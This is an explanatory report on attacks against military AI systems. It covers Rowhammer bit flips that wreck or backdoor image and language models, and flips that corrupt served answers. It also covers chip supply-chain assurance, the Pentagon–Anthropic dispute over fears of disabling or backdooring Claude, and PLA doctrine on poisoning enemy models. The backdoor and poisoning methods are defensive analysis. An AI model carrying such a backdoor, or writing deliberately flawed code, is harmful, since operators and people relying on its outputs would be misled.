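In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to carry out the attack on a separate graphics card, which contains a GPU (graphics processing unit) and its own memory. They produced eight bit flips across four memory banks on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card. They tried four of the flips on five well-known image models, moving each model in memory up to 50 times so that the flip hit different weights, and reported the worst result.

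Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit, and either one alone cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, depending on the model. ResNet50, for example, fell from 80 percent to less than 0.1 percent, the score expected from guessing among the 1,000 labels. The other two flips hit fraction bits and had almost no effect.

GPUHammer is too destructive for an enemy who wants to reduce accuracy without being noticed. An analyst whose software suddenly gets every label wrong will restart it, which reloads the correct weights.

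The attack also required error correction to be off and the attacker's program to take turns with the victim's on the same card. A military data centre probably meets neither condition, since strangers cannot rent time there and its cards are more likely to have error correction on. The attacker's program could still arrive inside a tampered update to one of NGC2's applications, but it would have to share a GPU with the model. The team also found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory.

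A drone's computer normally runs only its owner's software, so an attacker can't share the machine as another customer. An intruder would first have to get a program onto the drone. A program with full privileges could replace the model directly, so Rowhammer is useful to an intruder whose program has few privileges. Error correction may be off on a drone because it uses memory and slows processing, and a small computer has little of either to spare. NVIDIA's 2025 advice to turn on error correction covered Jetson, its line of small computers for robots and drones, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

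### From damaged weights to control of the machine

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that attacker and victim do not always have to share a card. A GPU keeps tables in its memory that determine which parts each program may use. The attack flipped a bit in one of these tables, which gave an ordinary program access to all of the card's memory. It then altered a single branch in a mathematical library that models rely on, and accuracy fell from as much as 80 percent to zero, although the weights were unchanged. The attack also took over the whole computer from the card, which is possible even if nobody else uses the card.

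Two other teams also took over the host computer from an NVIDIA card, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The IOMMU, which restricts the parts of main memory a device can reach, is off by default on many machines. The two teams' attacks worked only with it off, but GPUBreach worked with it on.

Attacks now also cause far more flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with error correction off. On the A6000 it produced about 114,000, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. It produced none on the tested cards with newer or different types of memory, including the stacked memory that data-centre cards use. That is encouraging, but the A6000 also looked fairly safe a year earlier, before a better method increased its flips by a factor of 7,000.

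### Planting a backdoor in a running model

With enough bit flips to choose from, an attacker can plant a backdoor instead of wrecking the model. Earlier methods targeted the ideal bits but often failed because hammering the memory also flipped others nearby. Roy and colleagues mapped every flip a particular memory module would produce, then searched for an arrangement of the weights in which all those flips together created the backdoor. In their tests, small image models gave the attacker's label to about 90 percent of pictures with the trigger and stayed above 83 percent accuracy on ordinary pictures.

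The bit flips account for only part of the attack's success. The trigger was a computed patch covering about a tenth of the picture. When Roy and colleagues kept one of their models out of weak memory, the patch alone produced the attacker's label 49 to 62 percent of the time. The flips added 33 to 41 percentage points for that model.

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) applied the method to chips whose processor and graphics unit share one memory, as is common in small computers. A program on the processor damaged weights that the graphics unit then used. Across six versions of three image models, the trigger worked 88.9 percent of the time on average. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from about 92 percent to an average of 86.3 percent, a drop that a test of the running model could reveal.

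The experiment used an Intel desktop processor, and the team has not tried it on a Jetson. Their program could also pause the victim's program at chosen moments, which a carefully configured system would not let an unrelated user do. The result still matters for drones because the attacker needed no access to the graphics unit. The backdoor also disappears when the model restarts, so an inspector who loads the model file from disk will find it clean.

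### Language models

A language model's size does not protect it from bit flips. Guo and colleagues cite work in which a single flip severely damaged a model with 14 billion weights. Their own method changes a model's answer to a chosen question with fewer than 50 flips and largely preserves its other answers. One altered model named William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States. The attacker has to know all the weights, which are easy to get if the model is openly published but difficult to get if they are kept secret.

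Attackers can also target the server's working memory instead of the weights. A language model server keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed. When many requests begin with the same instructions, it stores one copy of the results for those instructions and reuses it for all of them. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) used software to flip single bits in such a copy, choosing bits that would not make the output collapse. On a hard multiple-choice test, a flip changed 64 percent of the previously correct responses but made only 3.8 percent of them wrong. On trivia questions, it made 0.3 percent wrong.

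Some of this small effect may be ordinary instability. On the multiple-choice test, changing only which requests the server processed together caused wrong answers on 1.5 percent of the items. But the wrong answers mostly looked like normal mistakes, so staff would have little reason to suspect a fault. Nobody has yet shown that Rowhammer can flip a bit in a long-lived shared copy, and the developers of vLLM, the widely used server software in the test, rejected the researchers' report in April as implausible.

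A related weakness was confirmed in September. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the table that links each request to its stored results, which made one user's question draw on text from another's. The team also produced the fault with real Rowhammer flips. In 248 medical scenarios, between 5.2 and 41.1 percent of the answers recommended less urgent care but still seemed to fit the question. The share varied with the model and with which other language model judged the answers. On a shared military server, the same fault could make the answer to one officer's question depend on a document that someone else had supplied. The developers of vLLM and a similar program, Sonar, have proposed patches that check whether each link is valid.

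### Error correction and separate hardware

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. When one bit flips, some of the checks fail, and the combination of failures identifies the bit, so the memory controller can restore it. Two flips in the same block produce a combination that matches no single bit, so the controller can only report an error. Three flips can produce the same combination as a single flip of a fourth bit, in which case the controller changes that bit too and reports that it corrected the error.

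Error correction repairs every single-bit flip with modest overhead. On the A6000, the check bits take up about 6 percent of the memory, or 3 of its 48 gigabytes, and Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3 to 10 percent in AI programs when they tested GPUHammer. But they got past error correction with GPUThor. In four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it missed. They used both types of error to take control of the computer.

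Detected errors also help an attacker who only wants to interrupt work, because each error stops everything running on the card until someone resets it. The researchers caused about one an hour. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, the card is out of service 23 percent of the time (18 ÷ (60 + 18)).

NVIDIA responded in August with advice that OSG (2026), an American research computing network, passed on to its members. NVIDIA recommends combining error correction with the IOMMU, data-centre cards, error monitoring and a review of who shares each GPU. Giving every program its own card removes the easiest route to another program's data, but it is expensive, and the Pentagon is already short of computing power. Two programs that each need a GPU 40 percent of the time could share one card, but separating them requires two, each idle 60 percent of the time.

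### Checking the weights

A checksum on the weights detects any bit flip, including one that error correction missed. The software computes the checksum from the original file, computes it again from the copy in memory, and compares the results. Wang and colleagues timed this check on BridgeHammer's models, and it took 2.4 milliseconds for the smallest and 206 milliseconds for a 24-megabyte model. At the 24-megabyte model's rate, checking a language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights would take a little over two minutes.

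Wang and colleagues ran the check once, just before the model's first use, so it would miss later bit flips. The checksum takes 206 milliseconds, too long to run on every frame for a drone that films 30 frames a second and has 33 milliseconds for each. Checking once a minute would take only 0.3 percent of the time, but a damaged model could label up to 1,800 frames before the next check. Smaller pieces are easier to protect, and Yamamoto and Matsuura had earlier checked each shared block of a language model's stored results before every use. They caught all 120 flips they injected, with almost no loss of speed.

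Range checks add even less overhead. If all the weights in a layer normally lie between −1 and 1, the software can replace anything larger with 1. The damaged weight in the earlier example would then be 1 instead of 32,768, and the layer's total would be off by 0.5. But a weight that changes from 0.5 to −0.5 passes the check, and so does any flip in an 8-bit weight if the check allows the format's full range. Range checks therefore stop a model from collapsing but do much less against a backdoor.

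None of these checks on weights would have caught the altered library in GPUBreach or the altered table in BlockJack. An attacker who controls the whole computer can also falsify the result of a check, unless a separate device performs the check.

### Attack, radiation or wear

Bits also flip without an attacker. Particles from cosmic rays can change the charge in a memory cell, more often at a drone's altitude than on the ground, and ageing memory also causes errors. In a 2003 election in Schaerbeek, Belgium, a computer gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes. Because 4,096 is 2¹², the error suggested a single flipped bit, and a cosmic ray became the favoured explanation. A random flip in a 16-bit weight has a one in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit, so even a model's complete collapse may be an accident rather than an attack.

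The pattern of errors can suggest their cause. Radiation usually causes errors in scattered places, worn cells tend to fail repeatedly in the same place, and Rowhammer errors should stop when the program responsible stops. A sudden rise in corrected errors while one application is running would be suspicious. But Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's error counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors. Within 18 hours, their GPUThor attack had caused enough failures for the card to flag itself as faulty and eligible for replacement, so a technician following the normal procedure would send it back to the manufacturer.

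Dozens of bit flips that together make a model respond to one particular mark would be much stronger evidence of an attack. To find them, investigators have to copy the weights from memory before anyone restarts the model, then compare the copy with the original file. But restarting is the quickest repair, so staff will probably do that first during an operation.

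## Which suppliers of chips, models and updates can be trusted

No army can check everything it buys. Comparing a chip with its layout usually destroys the chip, and testers looking for a backdoor in a model have to guess the trigger. Buyers therefore also have to decide which suppliers to trust. U.S. officials have argued for years about which makers of custom chips to trust, and in 2026 the argument spread to language models.

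### Accredited foundries

A Pentagon rule requires programmes to buy custom chips for sensitive systems from suppliers accredited by the Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency. The best-known arrangement is the trusted foundry at GlobalFoundries, which took over IBM's chip business under a 2014 deal. People with security clearances handle the military designs inside a commercial factory, and a contract guarantees the Pentagon access.

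In May 2020 a senior Pentagon research official told an industry forum that the trusted-foundry approach had failed. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) records officials' reasons. A factory that makes the newest chips needs specialists from all over the world, and officials said it could not survive commercially if it met the trusted-foundry requirements. No such factory was accredited, and the accredited ones were falling further behind. The requirements also made no allowance for a change in chip design that lets customers load the secret part of many chips after manufacture, so the factory never has to see it.

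The chipmaking processes the Pentagon accredits are far behind the most advanced commercial ones. GlobalFoundries received accreditation for its 12-nanometre process in March 2023, and the Pentagon had no plan to accredit anything more advanced. Six months later, Apple was selling phones with 3-nanometre chips.

### Measuring the chip instead of trusting its maker

The Pentagon's alternative, quantifiable assurance, treats everything the Pentagon buys as unsafe until someone has validated it. A programme first analyses how an adversary could attack its chip, then chooses countermeasures and justifies any remaining risk. Outside evaluators check both steps.

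Much of the evidence comes from data that factories already collect for quality control. Suppose a batch of wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory makes chips, normally takes 70 days to process. If one batch takes 74 days and the records do not explain the extra four days, somebody may have had time to tamper with it. The records can also show whether the factory treated a military batch differently or made more chips than the customer ordered.

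A foundry could falsify its records, but it would have to make the entries from many automated machines agree. The more immediate problem is that the method requires foundries to share data they regard as trade secrets.

Congress told the Pentagon to set security standards for its chips by 1 January 2021, and the inspector general found that the Pentagon missed the deadline. The NSA was supposed to help lead the work but declined in April 2021 because it could not expand quickly enough. The official in charge of microelectronics also had no authority to decide which programmes the overstretched laboratories should help first. A deputy under secretary objected to the report, arguing that nobody could plan a transition until the new method had been shown to provide enough protection. The inspector general took no position on which approach was safer.

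A congressional committee worried that this demand for proof was an "insurmountable hurdle", since nobody can prove that any security method works. It asked the Air Force's chief scientist for an independent review. Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, reported the consensus of 27 experts from government, industry and universities, who called the choice between trusted foundries and quantifiable assurance a "false dichotomy". Using a trusted foundry mainly keeps designs secret. It relies on ordinary commercial practice to keep the chips free of tampering, without verifying that it does. Quantifiable assurance involves checking for tampering but cannot satisfy the laws on who may see classified designs. The panel also disliked the name "quantifiable assurance", because it thought people can judge assurance from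 evidence but cannot measure it.

This is also the main argument for keeping trusted foundries. Classified designs still need cleared staff to handle them, however good the factory's data is. Armed forces also need older kinds of chip, and the older factories that make them have little automation, so they produce few records worth analysing. The panel wanted both methods used together for the most sensitive applications.

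The panel considered mask and wafer production the least risky part of a chip's life, because an adversary would find it extremely difficult to change anything there undetected. It rated design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration as riskier, although the Pentagon had put most of its effort into securing manufacture. Becker's and Yang's teams did design trojans for attackers at a foundry, but their experiments showed only that such changes are physically possible, not that an employee could make them unnoticed in a busy modern factory. The rating is the expert judgement of a panel that included people from the chip industry.

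### Two trials of the new method

The first trial grew out of a military satellite navigation receiver. Its designers needed a chip that no accredited factory could make, and senior officials refused to exempt them from the rule requiring one. They proposed making the chip without its military functions and loading them afterwards. The State Department then ruled that the chips, as they left the factory, were not subject to arms export controls. Getting access to a commercial foundry took more than two years.

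The receiver programme also asked its contractors for complete designs so that government laboratories could check them. But some contractors had bought blocks from other companies under confidentiality agreements, and the designs arrived with important blocks missing. The laboratories could not rebuild the whole circuit and so could not fully check it. The panel rated this stage among the riskiest.

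In a second trial, two teams of defence contractors designed three chips for two commercial foundries. Both teams and both foundries delivered the data the government asked for, although people had to compile it by hand and its format varied widely. The trial tested only the lowest level of protection. The Pentagon's pilot programmes for the method had fewer than four full-time posts, according to figures it gave Coleman's panel.

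Neither approach covers the chips that run most military AI. Most chips in US military systems are ordinary commercial products, and programmes order custom ones only as a last resort. As of 2023 the Pentagon was developing quantifiable assurance for custom and configurable chips but not for commercial ones. An army that buys a server full of NVIDIA accelerators therefore has to rely largely on the manufacturer.

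### Levels of assurance

The Pentagon sorts custom chips by the harm their failure or subversion would do, because checking them all equally thoroughly would cost too much. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of assurance. At level 1, failure would noticeably reduce US capability, but essential operations could continue. At level 2, the consequences would be grave, but backups could take over and the failure would not spread to many other systems. At level 3, failure would interrupt essential operations, could spread across many systems at once and might threaten the government's existence.

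The official who approves a programme's major milestones sets the level for the whole system. Engineers then work out how badly the loss of each component would affect the system's mission, and look up the component's level:

| Level of the whole system | Negligible effect | Partial, acceptable loss | Serious, unacceptable loss | Mission fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None set | None set | 1 | 1 |
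| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The NSA illustrates the process with an aircraft at level 3. Among hypothetical components added to that example, a flight-control chip whose failure would end the mission stays at level 3. A chip in a secondary camera, whose loss would be acceptable, drops to level 2, and one that dims the cabin lights drops to level 1. But if the lighting chip has an unfiltered connection to the flight-control chip, it must return to level 3, because an attacker could use it to reach the flight controls. The NSA warns that even a simple chip that distributes power can be catastrophic if an adversary subverts it.

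This connection rule matters a lot for battle management software, because its purpose is to connect systems. If a sensor's custom chip can send unfiltered data to a level 3 server, the chip needs level 3 protection too. Engineers can avoid some of the cost by putting a filter between the two, but then the filter has to be trustworthy. Programme managers have a reason to argue for lower levels, because higher ones take more money and time.

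A component's level determines which attacks its designers must guard against. The NSA rates each attack by the access, technology and resources it would require, and by how useful it would be to the attacker. Attacks that require little and can be aimed precisely are a concern even at level 1. At level 3, designers must also consider blind attacks, whose target or outcome the attacker cannot control well. An example would be a flaw that randomly slowed thousands of chips, which an enemy might still find worthwhile if most of those chips were in the other side's command posts.

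On 25 August 2026 the NSA published two reports on custom chips, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. One catalogues threats in 18 categories, including design requirements, the designers' computer systems, design software and blocks bought from other companies. These four all concern work done before manufacture, which fits the Air Force panel's view of where the risk lies. The other recommends practices for level 1 and offers several countermeasures to choose from.

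The NSA's guide for designers of the least critical custom chips is the first of three planned reports, according to *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026). More than five years after the deadline set by Congress, designers working at levels 2 and 3 were still waiting for their guides.

### Signatures and lists of components

Developers can sign the file that holds a model's weights, just as they sign a firmware update. The signature shows where the file came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but a model with a backdoor can still have a valid signature.

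The best-known example is the attack on SolarWinds, an American maker of commercial network management software. In 2020, investigators found that Russian intelligence had broken into the system the company used to build this software. The hackers added a backdoor before the company signed the software, so the update that up to 18,000 customers installed had a valid signature.

Software companies can reduce this risk with reproducible builds, in which several independent groups build a program from the same source code and compare hashes. If one group's computer has been compromised, its hash will differ from the others. This check is rarely practical for a large model, because retraining one can cost many millions of dollars, and small differences in the order of calculations can produce different weights even without tampering.

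Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which invalidates the original signature. An army that fine-tunes a base model therefore has to sign the result itself and record the base model's hash. If something goes wrong, investigators can use that record to identify which company to ask, but they cannot easily tell whether the fault came from the original training or the fine-tuning.

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, with their versions and suppliers. It is most useful after someone discovers a bad component. When researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, in December 2021, many organisations spent weeks working out which of their products contained it. With complete lists, they could have searched them for Log4j. The NSA and other agencies published guidance on such lists in September 2025.

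An AI bill of materials also lists base models and training datasets, so it can reveal when two apparently separate products contain the same model. But the supplier writes the list, so a dishonest supplier can falsify it. The list is also less useful for models than for programs, because public databases record known flaws in particular versions of software, while backdoors in model weights are so hard to find that there are usually no records of them to check.

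### The supplier as a point of control

A supplier can also cause trouble after delivering a good product. It may go bankrupt, obey an order from its own government, or disagree with the customer about how to use the product. In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack by naval drones, and Elon Musk later confirmed that he had refused. SpaceX did not need a backdoor in the satellites or terminals because it ran the service and could decide where it worked.

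A supplier's control over a model depends mainly on where the weights are stored. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can alter, slow or stop it at any time. If the customer keeps a copy on a closed network, the supplier cannot reach it directly and can influence only the next version. In 2026 this distinction became central to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

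The Pentagon had good relations with Anthropic until late 2025. It had granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Then it demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

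On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its services without its usage restrictions. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which the Pentagon formalised in early March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's model, Claude, from their systems.

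Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". In his view, the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law, sought a role in approving operations and had become hostile in the press.

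Anthropic answered that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or its contractor had deployed it. The model's weights do not change during use, and Anthropic cannot see what military users type. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new version, which cloud providers and the Pentagon would test before anyone used it. Its ban on certain uses was a contract term that no software enforced.

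This answers most of the concern about interference during an operation, and the government did not rebut it in the California case. Tampering before delivery is harder to rule out. The company that trains a model could plant a backdoor that ordinary acceptance tests miss, and the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models leaves little time to look for one. But the same is true of every company that sells the Pentagon a language model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The remaining question was whether Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to plant a backdoor.

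### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The law in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or otherwise degrade it. The judge found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticism. She called the measures "illegal and baseless", but said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

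The government's own conduct weakened its case. It had treated Claude as essential to national security by threatening to use the Defense Production Act. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed the company about draft contract terms and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Agencies later began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity. The government could argue that a supplier may be acceptable for finding software flaws but not for running a war, but it gave the judge no evidence to explain the difference.

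The government's account of the ban's scope is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Its lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude to write software for national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley. If a vendor had hidden malicious behaviour in a model, the code the model wrote would be an obvious way for that behaviour to reach a weapon.

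A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the decision to exclude Claude. The majority, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented a national security risk covered by that law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to a case summary, it also held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

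The two rulings apply different laws, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they differ on how much evidence a government should need before it calls a domestic supplier a security risk. One reason for the majority's deference is that judges cannot easily assess a model's hidden behaviour, and a wrong guess could lead to deaths. But officials could use the same power against a company that had only refused their terms. Anthropic made this argument when it asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

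The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based the prediction on three major pro-executive panel rulings that the full court had reversed since 2018, which is a small number of cases for a forecast.

### Chinese open-weight models

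Anyone can download a model's published weights and run the model on their own computers. The developer then cannot stop the model or see how people use it, so in that respect an open-weight model from a rival country is safer than a friendly company's online service. The danger is that the developer may have put something harmful into the weights, deliberately or not.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The companies choose these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They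 want the government to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American alternatives.

The coding tool is the most relevant example for armed forces. A defence contractor's programmers could use such a tool even if nobody in the Pentagon had bought a Chinese model, and the code might end up in a battle management application. The application's component list would not normally include the model that helped write the code.

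Some evidence suggests that a model's origin can affect the code it writes. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The model wrote code with serious flaws in 19 percent of cases, but in 27 percent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than a planted backdoor, though a contractor would get the same flawed code either way. Reese and colleagues found no coordinated attacks among the public models they searched, so the case for a ban depends more on what China's government could demand of its companies than on anything researchers have found them doing.

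A ban would also make American companies pay more or use weaker models, at least until better American open-weight models appeared. A narrower rule could require contractors to disclose which models they use and to review the resulting code more carefully. This review would also catch flaws introduced by American models.

### China's questions to Nvidia

China has the same worry about American chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. It also pointed to calls in the US Congress for exported chips to report their location.

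Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", since anyone who found it could use it. He contrasted a kill switch with the features that track or wipe a phone, which the owner controls.

The regulator published no technical evidence, and China had a commercial reason to voice suspicion because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia had an equally clear reason to deny the charge. Outsiders cannot settle the question because they have neither the chip's full layout nor the source code of all its firmware. Iran's 2026 claim about American network equipment is also hard to test.

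Locating a chip is different from controlling it. A server can send the chip a random number and time how long it takes to return a signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away:

maximum distance = 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software for estimating where its chips were. Such software cannot stop a chip by itself. But if a government required chips to stop working when they failed a location check, the signed replies used to estimate location would become part of a remote shutdown system, and customers would depend on whoever ran the server to keep their chips working.

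### What each precaution costs

A country that insists on domestic chips gains control over who handles them but may have to accept older technology. *Major Concerns About Microelectronics* (Annett, Hanson and Giordano, 2025) calls for a ban on buying critical military chips from overseas, except from close allies under joint inspection. It cites undocumented communication devices found in Chinese-made solar power equipment. Because those devices were extra parts in civilian products, they are a stronger argument for inspecting imported equipment than for making every chip at home.

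A domestic factory also secures only one stage of production. In October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer for its Blackwell accelerators from a plant in Arizona, but companies in Taiwan still had to package such chips. The Air Force panel rated packaging as riskier than making wafers. A ban on foreign production would for now leave an army with much slower AI accelerators, and if the army was already short of computing power, the ban might degrade its systems more than an enemy would.

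Using several vendors protects an army from depending on one. On 1 May 2026, after the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the number of leading AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each vendor has a 2 percent chance per year of delivering a compromised model. With eight vendors, the chance of at least one such model is

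1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15, or 15 percent

If the vendors share the work equally, each compromised model affects only an eighth of it, so the average share of work affected stays at 2 percent. More vendors therefore mean more frequent but smaller failures. That advantage disappears if an intruder can move from one vendor's software to the rest, or if several vendors have built on the same base model. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation capacity to match. If the same staff now check eight companies' models, each model gets far less attention. The Army excludes NGC2 vendors that fail its security requirements, but this helps only if staff have time to check whether vendors meet them.

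Remote shutdown can be a useful safeguard when equipment is captured or stolen. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealership in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol, but found when it reached Chechnya that someone had locked it remotely. An army might want to lock a captured drone in the same way if its computer holds a secret model. But an enemy who stole the shutdown key could ground the whole fleet. The army can reduce that risk by holding the key itself instead of leaving it with the supplier, and by requiring two officers to approve each command.

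The army still has to decide what a drone should do when it receives no signal. If the drone keeps working until it is ordered to stop, whoever captures it can block its antenna and keep using it. If it stops unless it receives new permission every day, a day of successful jamming will shut down the army's own drones. A longer interval between permissions makes jamming less effective but gives a captor more time to use the drone.

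## Degrading an enemy's AI as state policy: doctrine, law and escalation

A state may plan ways to make an enemy army's AI fail, even if that army chooses its suppliers carefully. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), discusses such plans in its newspaper, and at least one American military lawyer wants the United States to secretly poison its rivals' models. No state has publicly admitted degrading another's military AI, so the debate relies on published doctrine, legal argument and reasoning about how crises unfold.

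### Data, algorithms and computing power

In May 2025, PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, published an article setting out a scheme for "counter-AI" operations. *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025) attributes the article to Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie. According to Defense One, the article argued that the most reliable way to defeat an enemy's AI is to attack its data, algorithms and computing power at the same time.

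| Target | Methods in PLA writing | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Junk or corrupted examples; coatings and emitters that give one vehicle the radar, heat or engine-vibration profile of another | Access to the data supply, or only to the scene in front of the sensor |
| Algorithms | Inputs that exploit a model's weak spots; interference with the reward signals that guide it; unexpected manoeuvres | Knowledge of how the model responds |
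| Computing power | "Hard" means: physical strikes and cyberattacks on data centres and links. "Soft" means: electromagnetic noise that ties up the computers | Weapons or intruders that can reach the data centre, or transmitters near the sensors |

A 2024 study by PLA researchers used "soft" more broadly, to include polluted data, backdoors and inputs computed to fool a model.

One practical reason to combine the attacks is that noise can use up the computing power needed to check for bad data. A defender who suspects bad data can compare more sensors or run each picture through several models, but may have to drop those checks to keep up if noise has doubled the number of signals to process.

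The three targets (data, computing power and algorithms) come from a February 2020 article in PLA Daily (2020), which named them as advantages that the PLA itself should build.

A 2021 article in PLA Daily used the 1944 Normandy landings to explain deception with data. According to the article, the Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft over the Calais area for every one they sent over Normandy, and they bombed Calais twice as heavily. A program that estimated the landing site from the share of Allied activity would have given Calais a probability of two thirds. The Germans collected the misleading data themselves, so the Allies did not need access to German records. The article predicted that such deception would spread from people to machines and go on in peacetime as well as war.

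### Intent and ability

PLA Daily is a fair guide to what China's military leaders want their officers to read. Editors check that its contents agree with military and party positions, according to the translator's introduction to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, another PLA Daily article. But an article in its Military Forum pages is not an order, and it does not show that any unit can do what it describes. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 PLA-linked articles, warns that academic writing may not match operational practice.

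Purchase requests are better evidence of intent because the buyer has to pay for what it requests. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found many requests for technology to detect US naval forces, as well as requests for tools to generate and detect deepfakes. Deepfake tools could support a deception campaign, but they would not get poisoned data into Maven.

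PLA writers also write openly about the PLA's own problems. Morris and colleagues describe complaints about incompatible equipment, data locked in separate systems and officers who cannot use that data well. A military with these problems might still be good at corrupting an enemy's data, since a small specialist team could do that.

China's own models could be targeted too. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, reports that a state-owned defence institute applied for a patent on training a military language model with several kinds of intelligence, including open-source material. Anyone who can publish such material might be able to influence a model trained this way. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found that PLA Daily authors acknowledge the risk of manipulation by an adversary.

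### What other governments have published

Official American documents mostly treat the degradation of military AI as a threat to defend against. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons lists supply-chain infiltration, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. US joint doctrine allows forces to degrade and manipulate enemy information systems, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a doctrine specifically for attacking AI models.

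*US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence*, a 2025 opinion piece in C4ISRNET, proposes polluting language models, exploiting the biases of enemy leaders and using radio-frequency weapons against the hardware. It also suggests using Conway's law, the observation that software tends to mirror the structure of the organisation that built it, to look for flaws. In Taiwan, Chang Chih-wei's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in a navy journal, recommends data pollution and tactical deception against Chinese decision-support systems. Chang fears that these systems can fill gaps in what they observe and so find forces that Taiwan has hidden. Neither article is government policy.

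Russia's defence ministry published its views on conflict in the "information space" in 2011. The document treats damage to information systems and psychological influence on a population as parts of one contest. It predates today's AI and has no separate scheme for attacking models.

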